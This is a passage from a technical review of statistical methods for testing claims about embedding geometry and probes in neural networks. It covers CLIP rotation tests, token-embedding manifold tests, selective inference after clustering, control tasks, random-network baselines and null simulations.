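For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, both statistics lay far outside their null distributions. Zhao and colleagues show this in histograms but don't give p-values. For images of white noise passed through CLIP, the p-values were 0.62 (kurtosis) and 0.81 (Varimax). For random numbers that never went through the model, they were 0.55 and 0.60.

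These controls are reassuring but limited, since a valid test should give evenly spread p-values over many noise datasets, and a few values above 0.5 cannot establish that. The p-values for the white-noise images also rose as $k$ increased. Zhao and colleagues expected this because extra directions add noise and reduce power. But lower power raises p-values only if there is structure to detect, so CLIP's embeddings of noise may have some structure.

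The Varimax statistic can also miss a balanced binary concept. Suppose one of 50 directions contains such a concept, like the toy model's two clouds at $\delta=5\sigma$, and the others contain Gaussian noise. The kurtosis along that direction is about −1.5, which raises $TS_1$. But Varimax chooses the rotation with the largest fourth powers, and along this direction they are smaller than in Gaussian noise. The best rotation therefore spreads the concept over all 50 directions, and $TS_2$ is no higher than for noise. The kurtosis is positive only when fewer than about 21% or more than about 79% of the images have the concept. Varimax is therefore better suited to rare concepts, such as ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, than to balanced ones.

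Rejecting rotational invariance does not show that the directions match human concepts. Points spread evenly through a cube lack rotational invariance because a cube has corners, but the cube's axes need not mean anything. Image resolution or a watermark could also create a preferred direction.

Zhao and colleagues treat the directions from a Varimax rotation as concepts. They prove that Varimax recovers the true components, up to order and sign, if the components are independent and each has positive kurtosis. Real concepts are probably not independent. For example, boats tend to appear in pictures with water.

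The evidence that the directions are meaningful comes from inspecting and editing them. One direction, which Zhao and colleagues picked by hand, grouped images of butterflies feeding on flowers, and a randomly chosen one grouped images of screws and similar objects. They also removed background directions from embeddings of Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background tends to match the type of bird. This raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 38.1% to 60.7%. A similar edit on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, raised it only from 74.2% to 75.1%.

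### Features that do not split into simpler parts

The rotation test applies to a whole cloud of points. A narrower question is whether a structure that spans several dimensions is a single feature. For example, a place name's latitude and longitude fill a plane, but they are better described as two separate features.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into parts $a$ and $b$ in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, which Engels and colleagues call "separable" (a different meaning from two classes lying apart). Or the feature may be a mixture of pieces that are never active together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature $f$ comes:

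$$S(f)=\min I(a;b),$$

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\Pr\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the parts of a feature over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. In two dimensions, Engels and colleagues estimate $S$ by trying many angles and $M_\epsilon$ by gradient descent, with $\epsilon=0.1$.

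Both numbers are necessary. A round Gaussian cloud has a mixture index of only 8%, but its coordinates are independent, so $S=0$ and the cloud is reducible. Points spread evenly around a thin ring have a higher mixture index because a band along the ring's edge contains 22% of them. But however the axes are rotated, fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the ring cannot be split into independent parts.

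Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each embedding from a few vectors in a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the embeddings from one cluster at a time, and averaged the two indices over several planes. They ranked the clusters by $(1-M_\epsilon)\,S$. The clusters for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century, whose members lie in order around a circle, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. An alternative ranking put them 8th, 105th and 12th.

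Engels and colleagues had already found these circles by eye, so the ranks are not independent evidence of structure. They show only that the indices agree fairly well with visual judgement. The indices also have no null distribution, so nobody can say how high a score must be to be surprising. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of reducibility may be subjective and that their definitions are purely statistical. The second limitation is visible in GPT-2, which has a circle for the days of the week but solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is".

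### Token embeddings and smooth surfaces

Some theory assumes that embeddings lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with a fixed number of dimensions. Cheng and Xie's result on the power of kernel tests, for instance, requires data that lie near one. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption for token embeddings. Unlike the sentence embeddings discussed so far, these are fixed vectors, one per vocabulary item, that a language model looks up before it processes any context.

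For each token, Robinson and colleagues count the other tokens within a distance $r$. If the tokens lie on a $D$-dimensional manifold, the count grows like $r^D$ for small $r$, so a plot of its logarithm against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $D$. A bend in the line at small $r$ is evidence against a manifold.

They also test a looser null hypothesis, the fibre bundle, which allows different dimensions at small and large scales. A long, narrow strip of paper is an example. Small circles drawn on it fill in two dimensions, while large ones can grow only along its length, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues prove that in a fibre bundle the slope can fall as $r$ grows but not rise. A significant rise therefore rejects both hypotheses. They tested every token at a cut-off of 0.001:

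| Model | Tokens | Rejecting a manifold | Rejecting a fibre bundle | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

The last column gives the number of false positives expected from valid tests with no correction for multiple testing, and it is very close to the number of manifold rejections. Robinson and colleagues report using a Holm-Bonferroni correction. If the p-values include it, the resemblance is a coincidence, and even a few rejections would be strong evidence. If they don't, most of the listed tokens could be false positives. Even then, multiplying each model's smallest p-value by its number of tokens would give about 0.01 or less, which is fairly good evidence that each space is irregular somewhere. Rerunning the correction would show which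 case applies.

Interpreting individual tokens is more speculative. Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings cause irregularities, and point to "affect" and "monitor" among the tokens that failed the test. But many common English words have several meanings, so supporting this explanation would require a comparison with the tokens that passed.

The radius is another weak point, because the straight-line rule holds only at distances that are small relative to the surface's curvature. Robinson and colleagues chose the limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a tightly curved manifold could also produce rejections. Their test can reject smoothness, but it doesn't show what structure the space has instead.

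### Why clusters always differ

A more common approach is to run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings and then test whether the clusters differ. This is circular, because the algorithm already separated the embeddings into groups that differ.

A standard normal distribution has no clusters, but an algorithm that looks for two clusters in 200 draws from it will split them near zero. The halves have means of about −0.8 and +0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each, so a t-test gives $t\approx19$ and a p-value below $10^{-40}$. A permutation test does not help, because it compares the algorithm's labels, which were computed from the positions of the points, with shuffled labels that have nothing to do with position. A probe would also do extremely well on held-out points, because the label depends only on which side of the split the number is on.

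Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, ran a similar simulation. They drew 100 points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian, grouped them into three clusters, and tested whether two randomly chosen clusters had different means. Over 2,000 such datasets, the standard test gave far too many small p-values. Choosing the layer with the widest separation and testing it on the same data is a milder form of this mistake.

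### Comparing with a single Gaussian

One remedy is to cluster the null data too. SigClust tests the null hypothesis that all the points come from one Gaussian. Its test statistic is the cluster index, the variation within two clusters divided by the total variation. The analyst estimates the Gaussian's variances, simulates many datasets from it, clusters each one, and checks whether the real data's index is unusually low compared with the simulated ones.

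Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, derive the index for a Gaussian with no clusters:

$$1-\frac2\pi\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest variance in any direction and the sum is the total variance. In one dimension this is 0.36, which is what the 200 normal numbers would give. Two real clusters $5\sigma$ apart would give 0.14. In 2,880 dimensions, the same gap gives 0.9978 against 0.9984 for a matching Gaussian, so the simulated values have to be very accurate.

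That accuracy depends on the estimated variances. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, no clusters, and one direction whose variance was 100 times that of the others. At the 0.05 level, the original SigClust rejected in all 100 datasets. Their improved version rejected in none of them, and in no more than 5% of datasets in any of 31 settings. This matters for language models because their embeddings have a few high-variance directions. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the approach to trees of nested clusters.

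A significant result means that the data are not one Gaussian, but they may not form clusters either. For example, SigClust rejects the single-Gaussian hypothesis for points spread evenly over a disc. It can also miss distinctions that matter. The improved version gave a p-value of 1 for two subtypes of breast cancer, and Huang and colleagues explain that the subtypes form one stretched cloud with an important clinical division inside it. A concept could divide a cloud of embeddings in the same way.

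### Accounting for the clustering step

Gao and colleagues keep the clusters and correct the p-value. Their selective test considers only datasets in which the algorithm would have produced the same two clusters, and computes how often these have a gap at least as large as the real one. In practice, the method slides the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means and records the set $\mathcal S$ of gaps at which the algorithm still finds them. For clusters of $n_1$ and $n_2$ points in $q$ dimensions,

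$$p=\Pr\big(\phi\ge\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\phi\in\mathcal S\big),\qquad \phi\sim\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1{n_1}+\tfrac1{n_2}}\;\chi_q .$$

In one example, the gap between two clusters is 4, and the algorithm would find the same clusters at any gap above 2.8. The test therefore compares 4 only with other gaps above 2.8, which makes it much weaker evidence of real clusters. In simulations without clusters, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) later adapted the method to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapted it to single coordinates.

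The formula assumes Gaussian noise with a known $\sigma$ that is the same in every direction. Gao and colleagues also allow any known covariance matrix, but nobody knows the noise covariance of a language model's embeddings. Overestimating $\sigma$ still controls the false positive rate in large samples but reduces power. The null hypothesis is only that the two clusters have the same average true position, so if embeddings change gradually with sentence length, the test can correctly reject it even when there are no distinct groups.

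### Fresh data needs fresh labels

Finding the clusters in one half of the data and testing them in the other does not solve the problem, because the points in the second half still need cluster labels. The usual method assigns each point to the nearest cluster. In the one-dimensional example, new numbers above zero go into one group and those below zero into the other, so the t-test is just as misleading as before. Gao and colleagues assigned new points by their three nearest neighbours and again found far too many small p-values.

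A researcher can test the clusters on new texts if the labels do not depend on the embeddings. The researcher could read the original texts in each cluster, guess the concept that distinguishes them, and write a labelling rule. Annotators who have not seen the embeddings would then apply the rule to the new texts. Because the clusters were used only to form the hypothesis, the researcher could check it on the new texts with any of the tests for labelled data.

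## Comparing against untrained networks, random concepts and the input text

A small p-value from a label-shuffling test shows that embeddings carry information about the label, but that information need not come from training. The words of a tweet already give some indication of whether it is hateful, and even a network with random weights preserves much of that information in its embeddings. Measuring what training contributed therefore requires a stronger baseline.

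| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Do the embeddings carry any information about the label? |
| Control task | How well could the same probe do by recognising individual words? |
| Untrained network | Is the label easier to predict from the trained network than from the same architecture with random weights? |
| Random concepts | Do arbitrary sets of words show the same geometry? |
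| Input text | Do the embeddings improve on what a simple classifier learns from the text? |

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech takes the embedding of one word in a sentence and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. It could do well without any grammar, by recognising "walk" and remembering that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to measure how far this shortcut goes. They drew a random tag for every distinct word, with roughly the same frequencies as the 45 real tags, and kept it wherever the word occurred. Then they trained the same kind of probe on the random tags and computed

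$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real tags}-\text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

A control task must give each word the same random tag wherever it appears. For example, "walk" has the same tag in the training and test sentences, so a probe that recognises the word can predict its tag. If the tags were shuffled token by token, a probe could learn nothing useful for new sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as random labels for inputs. Taken literally, that is ordinary label shuffling, and selectivity would only be accuracy above chance.

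Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs, did not reliably help. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

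Low selectivity is not evidence that the embeddings lack grammatical information. A probe with 92.8% accuracy on random tags could not have a selectivity above 7.2 points, even if it tagged every word correctly. The probes' accuracies on real tags are almost identical here, so differences in selectivity mostly reflect how well each probe memorises words.

Accuracy on the control task seems to depend on the embeddings as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that only the probe could learn it. In their comparison of ELMo's layers, linear probes were slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but their selectivity was higher, at 31.4. This implies an accuracy on random tags of about 65%, compared with 71% for the first layer. The probe was the same, so the difference must come from the embeddings, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word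 identity is easier to access in the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirms the dependence more directly, because accuracy on random tags dropped substantially with all three of its probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is trivial. A lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it by returning each word's training tag, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3% of test words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of words, the table is right $1-0.03\times0.87=97.4\%$ of the time. The objection describes the task fairly, but a probe receives a vector instead of a word, so it must also identify the word from the vector. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily word identity can be recovered from the embedding.

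That is still useful to know, and researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, assigns random tags to words in the same way. The method is harder to apply to whole sentences, because most sentences occur only once and a probe can't predict one sentence's random label from another's. The nearest equivalent would be to give random labels to authors or documents, which would show how much a probe gains by recognising them.

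### Networks with random weights

Replacing trained weights with random ones removes what training contributed but keeps the architecture and the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (first released in December 2025, later revised) makes this comparison a hypothesis test. The analyst runs the same probe on the trained network and on $B$ random ones, then applies the permutation formula using the random networks in place of shuffles. With $B=100$, the trained network passes the 0.05 cut-off if no more than four random networks reach its accuracy.

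The revised paper reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks and 10-fold cross-validation. In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from averaged BERT embeddings. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

Random networks do well because random word vectors still tell words apart. Suppose each word has a random vector $e_w$ of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the width of this BERT model, and a sentence's embedding is the average of its words' vectors. Take five positive and five negative words, set $\beta_w=+1$ or $-1$ accordingly, and use the probe direction

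$$u=\sum_w \beta_w e_w .$$

For a 20-word sentence that contains one of these words, the score multiplied by 20 is $\pm1$ plus about 200 dot products between different random vectors. Each product has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}=0.036$, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The sign of the score is right about 97% of the time, even though the vectors contain no information about meaning, because the probe has learned from its labels that "terrible" is negative. Random layers above the word vectors weaken this signal but do not necessarily remove it.

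The sentiment result is only weak evidence that training added nothing. Each probe had 900 training sentences in 768 dimensions, and by Cover's theorem almost any labelling of so few points is linearly separable. A probe trained on so little data may generalize too poorly to benefit from better embeddings. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might well make the difference significant.

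In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, so the test measures only what the trained network adds.

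The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. In this experiment, the random networks kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the blocks above them. $R^2$ was about 0.45 for the token embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained blocks scored slightly higher than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

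A gap of twenty-five standard deviations is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may still be small. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, a gain of 0.05 in $R^2$ would produce that gap. This null is also a narrower test than full randomisation. It shows that the blocks add something to the token embeddings, but not whether the 0.45 comes from training, the spelling of the names, or both.

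Researchers can choose other nulls to locate a contribution more precisely. Randomising one block shows whether that block matters, and a partly trained checkpoint shows what later training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the embedding space, but these don't help with most separation tests. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so the distance ratio, a Gaussian-kernel MMD and a probe with the usual penalty on squared weights all give the same result as before. Every rotated version therefore ties with the original, and the p-value is 1. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that a particular neuron responds to hate speech.

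### Random concepts and the geometry of hierarchies

Some researchers claim more than separation. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that a hierarchy of concepts appears as right angles. They study unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors (one per token) that a language model multiplies with its final embedding to score possible next tokens. Before measuring angles, they whiten these vectors, transforming them so that their variance across the vocabulary is the same in every direction.

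Their theory starts from what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to an embedding should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. All animal words must then have the same dot product with the vector. The difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors shifts probability from other animals to mammals, so it should be perpendicular to the "animal" vector:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp \ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}} .$$

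The theory also represents a set of categories as a polytope with one corner per category, so mammals, birds and fish form a triangle. Park and colleagues found the predicted shapes in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, ran the same code on other word lists, including one of emotions and one of nonsense categories such as "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine". The nonsense categories also produced right angles and polytopes, and joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. The critique attributes these results to random vectors being nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. A later version presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large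 Language Models*, calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

The objection to the polytopes seems right, because any three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on a line, so we learn almost nothing from finding one. The triangle's size may be more informative. A commenter who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. A member of Park's team replied under the post that the contribution was to define concept vectors with a meaningful length, from which polytopes follow.

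High dimension alone cannot explain the right angles. If the "mammal" and "animal" vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$ would be −0.71, because the difference contains the "animal" vector with a minus sign. Park and colleagues made a similar check in a revised version of the paper. When they replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen one, the cosine was far from zero.

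What can explain it is that every mammal word is also in the list of animal words. Suppose the words have random vectors with squared length $d$, and each concept's vector is the average over its list. If the parent list has $N$ words, then

$$v_{\text{child}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}}=\frac dN=\lVert v_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2$$

on average, so the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent. This holds for any nested lists, including nonsense. Park and colleagues give essentially this derivation and confirm it by shuffling the vectors among the words, which leaves the cosine near zero.

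In their reply, Park and colleagues conceded that the original baselines were insufficient and described a new control. They estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's list no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They concluded that the right angles reflect semantic structure.

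The −0.2 comes from the split. With random vectors, the split leaves $v_{\text{child}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}}$ at $d/N$ but raises $\lVert v_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2$ to $d/(0.7N)$, because the average covers fewer words. If the parent list is two to four times as long as the child list, the expected cosine is between −0.24 and −0.16. This doesn't happen with the real vectors because what the words in a real category have in common outweighs the sampling noise. The control therefore shows that the real concept vectors are more than noise. Two other results in the paper support this. Held-out words of a category project onto its vector about as strongly as the training words do, and related categories such as mammals and birds have clearly similar vectors. Shuffling removes both effects.

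But none of this shows that the right angles depend on a natural hierarchy. Consider an invented parent category made up of equal numbers of animals and tools, with mean vectors $a$ and $t$. The parent's mean is $(a+t)/2$, the difference between child and parent is $(a-t)/2$, and their dot product is

$$\tfrac14\big(\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert t\rVert^2\big).$$

This is zero whenever the two means have the same length, even though "animals and tools" is not a natural concept. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator than the mean, but it favours directions along which all the parent's words score similarly, which also pushes the result towards zero. Invented parent concepts that combine real categories would be a better control than shuffled words.

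The result also depends on whitening, since Park and colleagues find that the right angles disappear without it. According to the reply, the critique's plot could not show how joy and sadness are related because it was made without estimating a vector for joy. In correspondence reported by the critique's author, Park's team also argued that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so there is no reason to expect their directions to be opposite.

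### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A trained network can pass all these tests on a concept that the text gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading a probe's score against two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a restricted set of information $O$, and the ceiling is the best score available from the full input $I$. For a numerical target $T$, the best $R^2$ that any set of information $A$ allows is

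$$\rho_A^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)-\mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid A)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)},$$

so the floor is $\rho_O^2$ and the ceiling is $\rho_I^2$. The gap between them is the headroom. If a probe on the embeddings $H$ has a score of $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U_H=\frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

For example, a study by Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2-70B's embeddings of their names, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Garg trained ordinary regression models on nothing but the names' spelling, as counts of sequences of two to four characters, and got 0.61. This is less surprising than it sounds, since place names in Poland and Japan look quite different. With the ceiling set to 1,

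$$U_H=\frac{0.91-0.61}{1-0.61}=0.77 .$$

The probe explains about three quarters of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained. In the Pythia-160m experiment, token embeddings gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 on the same collection of places, lower than what Garg got from spelling, though the regression methods and data splits differed.

The spelling of a name contains everything the model receives, so by the formula above the floor and the ceiling would be equal, as Garg acknowledges. In practice, the floor is what a simple model can learn from the text using the probe's training data, and the headroom is what the language model adds through knowledge or computation. A high $U_H$ is therefore consistent with a memorised list of coordinates as well as with a map-like representation.

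Both reference points are uncertain for language models. If noise in the data limited the true ceiling to 0.95, $U_H$ for world places would be 0.88. If a better spelling model scored 0.70, $U_H$ would be 0.70. Neither change would alter the qualitative conclusion.

### Four probing studies

Garg applied the method to published claims about geography, the board game Othello, truth and user demographics. The scores below are $R^2$ for geography and accuracy for the rest.

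| Target | Floor | Probe | $U_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| New York City places, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
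| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The geography claim holds for the world and the United States, but not within New York City. The New York City strings often include borough names and numbers, and the probe's score falls within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37.

The Othello studies probed a network trained only on sequences of moves. Placing a disc flips some of the opponent's discs, so knowing the board requires tracking flips. Garg's floor uses features that record who placed a disc on each square and how recently, but ignores flips. A linear probe for black and white squares does worse than this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the board. When the squares are instead labelled relative to the player about to move, a linear probe recovers nearly all the headroom. This supports the claim that the network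 represents the board in that encoding.

Wording alone is enough to identify true statements with 97–99% accuracy in datasets of statements such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", because the number words largely determine the answer. The accuracy of a probe trained and tested on those datasets is therefore little evidence that the model represents truth. Transfer to a different kind of statement is much better evidence. The published probe, trained on number comparisons, judges Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, although wording learned from the comparisons is useless for that task.

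Transfer can also make the floor misleading. Cues learned from "larger than" statements reverse for "smaller than" statements, and the text-only classifier got every one wrong. Dividing by headroom makes no sense when the floor is 0%, so Garg compares the raw accuracies instead. The published probes reached only 7% with Llama-2-13B and 55% with the 70B model, so the truth direction did not transfer here either.

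The claim about user demographics does worst in these comparisons. Probes of Llama-2-Chat predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only words and character sequences did about as well. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with those attributes, so the text contained clues to the attributes by design. Some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 76–90%. He concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The $U_H$ values help little here, because with a floor of 0.98, one percentage point is half of the possible improvement.

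### Conditional probing

A probe can score at or below the floor even when the embeddings contain information that the text features lack. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. The text features contain only the first part, and the embeddings contain only the second. Both have an $R^2$ of 0.5, so $U_H$ is 0, although the embeddings contain everything about the target that the text features lack.

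Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, handles this case. The analyst trains one probe on the baseline features and another on the baseline features and embeddings together, and reports the gain:

$$R^2_{O,H}-R^2_O .$$

In the example, the gain is 0.5. Hewitt and colleagues used a model's own context-free word embeddings as the baseline to find out what deeper layers add, but text features also work as a baseline. Garg shows that, with ideal predictors, dividing the gain by the headroom gives a score at least as high as $U_H$, so a low $U_H$ may understate what the embeddings add.

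For Othello, the two methods agree. Adding the embeddings to the disc-placement features lowers a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001 when squares are labeled black or white, and raises it by 0.18 when they are labeled mine or theirs. Garg does not report conditional scores for geography, so Llama-2's embeddings of New York City places may still contain information that spelling lacks. This possibility matters most for the 7B model, whose $R^2$ of 0.22 is well below the floor.

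Conditional probing doesn't compare a result with the best possible score, so the conditional gain can fall when the data change even if the representation is no worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. In new data where random error within each study was a larger share of the variation, the $R^2$ for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the conditional gain, measured with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Both fell because the new data contained less information about the precision, not because the representation got worse. The best possible $R^2$ also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while $U_H$ hardly changed (0.78 and 0.82).

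Noisy labels similarly lower the accuracy ceiling. By the earlier estimate for the election tweets, one annotator would reject about a third of another's hateful labels, so a human could match only about 81% of the labels on balanced classes. If word counts classify 70% of the tweets correctly and a probe classifies 75%, the probe achieves 17% of the possible improvement over word counts with a ceiling of 100%, but 45% with a ceiling of 81%.

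## Checking false positives, power and confounds

Baselines help interpret a result only if the test behind it works. Researchers can check a test by running it on data for which they already know the answer. It should seldom find a difference where there is none and usually find one large enough to matter. A test that meets both requirements can still mislead if the two classes differ in something besides the concept.

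### Data with known answers

Validating a test takes four steps:

1. Create many datasets with no difference between the classes, run the full analysis on each, and count the rejections.
2. Plant a difference of known size in each dataset and count the detections. Repeat with other sizes.
3. Run the analysis on a positive control, a real difference that the test must detect, and on a negative control, a comparison in which it must find nothing.
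4. Repeat these checks on other datasets and models.

With a cut-off of 0.05, a valid test should reject about 50 of 1,000 null datasets, and the count will usually fall between 36 and 64. With only 200 datasets, the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a test with a true false-positive rate of 7% could easily pass.

Splitting real embeddings into groups produces null data that keeps their uneven variances. Gaussian noise is the easiest null data to simulate, but it lacks them. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* repeatedly divided normal mice into two groups and compared their brain activity, so every significant difference was a false positive. One correction based on Gaussian random fields produced at least one false positive in 62% of comparisons instead of 5%. Permutation tests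 always kept to the intended rate.

An analyst could divide a set of Shakespeare lines into two arbitrary classes in the same way. But splitting single sentences at random is a weak check on a permutation test, because it repeats the shuffling the test relies on. If the real labels apply to whole documents, the arbitrary ones should too, because otherwise the check can't reveal the errors that come from shuffling sentences individually.

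To plant an effect, the analyst can add a fixed vector to every embedding in one of the arbitrary classes. The vector's length sets the size of the effect. Its direction also matters because kernel tests easily miss differences along low-variance directions. Without this check, it is hard to know which effects a non-significant result rules out.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) used this kind of simulation to test a method that searches a layer for informative units (single coordinates). The simulated network took DNA sequences containing 32 short patterns as input and had one unit per pattern. Sixteen of the patterns affected the quantity to be predicted. In 200 replications at each of five sample sizes, the chance of any false rejection stayed near the intended 5%. Power approached 100% with 2,000 or more sequences. Picking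 the 16 units with the largest average activations instead included an uninformative unit almost every time.

A negative control can also expose a mismatch between an experiment's design and its analysis. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging. Conditions A and B appear in four runs, in the orders AB, AB, BA and BA. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the measurement is 10 in the first trial of every run and 20 in the second. Both conditions then average 15, so a t-test correctly shows no difference between them.

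Cross-validation gives a very different result, an accuracy of 0%. If the first run is the test set, the training values are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so a classifier learns that high values mean A. In the test run A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens with every other run. Because the order is balanced across the whole experiment, leaving out one run unbalances the training set. A study of embeddings could have this problem if it balances sentence templates across classes overall but not within each fold.

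Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design variables (here, trial order), on additional control measurements and on simulated null data. A t-test on trial order would not have detected the problem.

### The null simulation in "Before the Choice"

Even a simple chance level can be wrong. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, asked whether a language model represents the path it does not take. Gemma-4-31B-it was given the rules of a small symbolic maze and chose between two actions. A probe used the model's activations just before its answer to predict which of two states on the rejected branch, X or Y, led to a reward. The mazes came in matched pairs, with X correct in one and Y in the other.

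The original plan counted a pair as a success if the probe was right in both mazes, and took chance to be ½ × ½ = 0.25. This assumes that the two guesses are independent, which they need not be:

| Probe with no information | Both mazes right | Accuracy per maze |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently | 25% | 50% |
| Gives the same answer twice | 0% | 50% |
| Gives opposite answers | 50% | 50% |

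When Sion simulated probes that gave opposite answers at random, the 0.25 rule rejected the null hypothesis in 100% of the datasets, because with 200 pairs a success rate of 50% is about eight standard errors above 25%.

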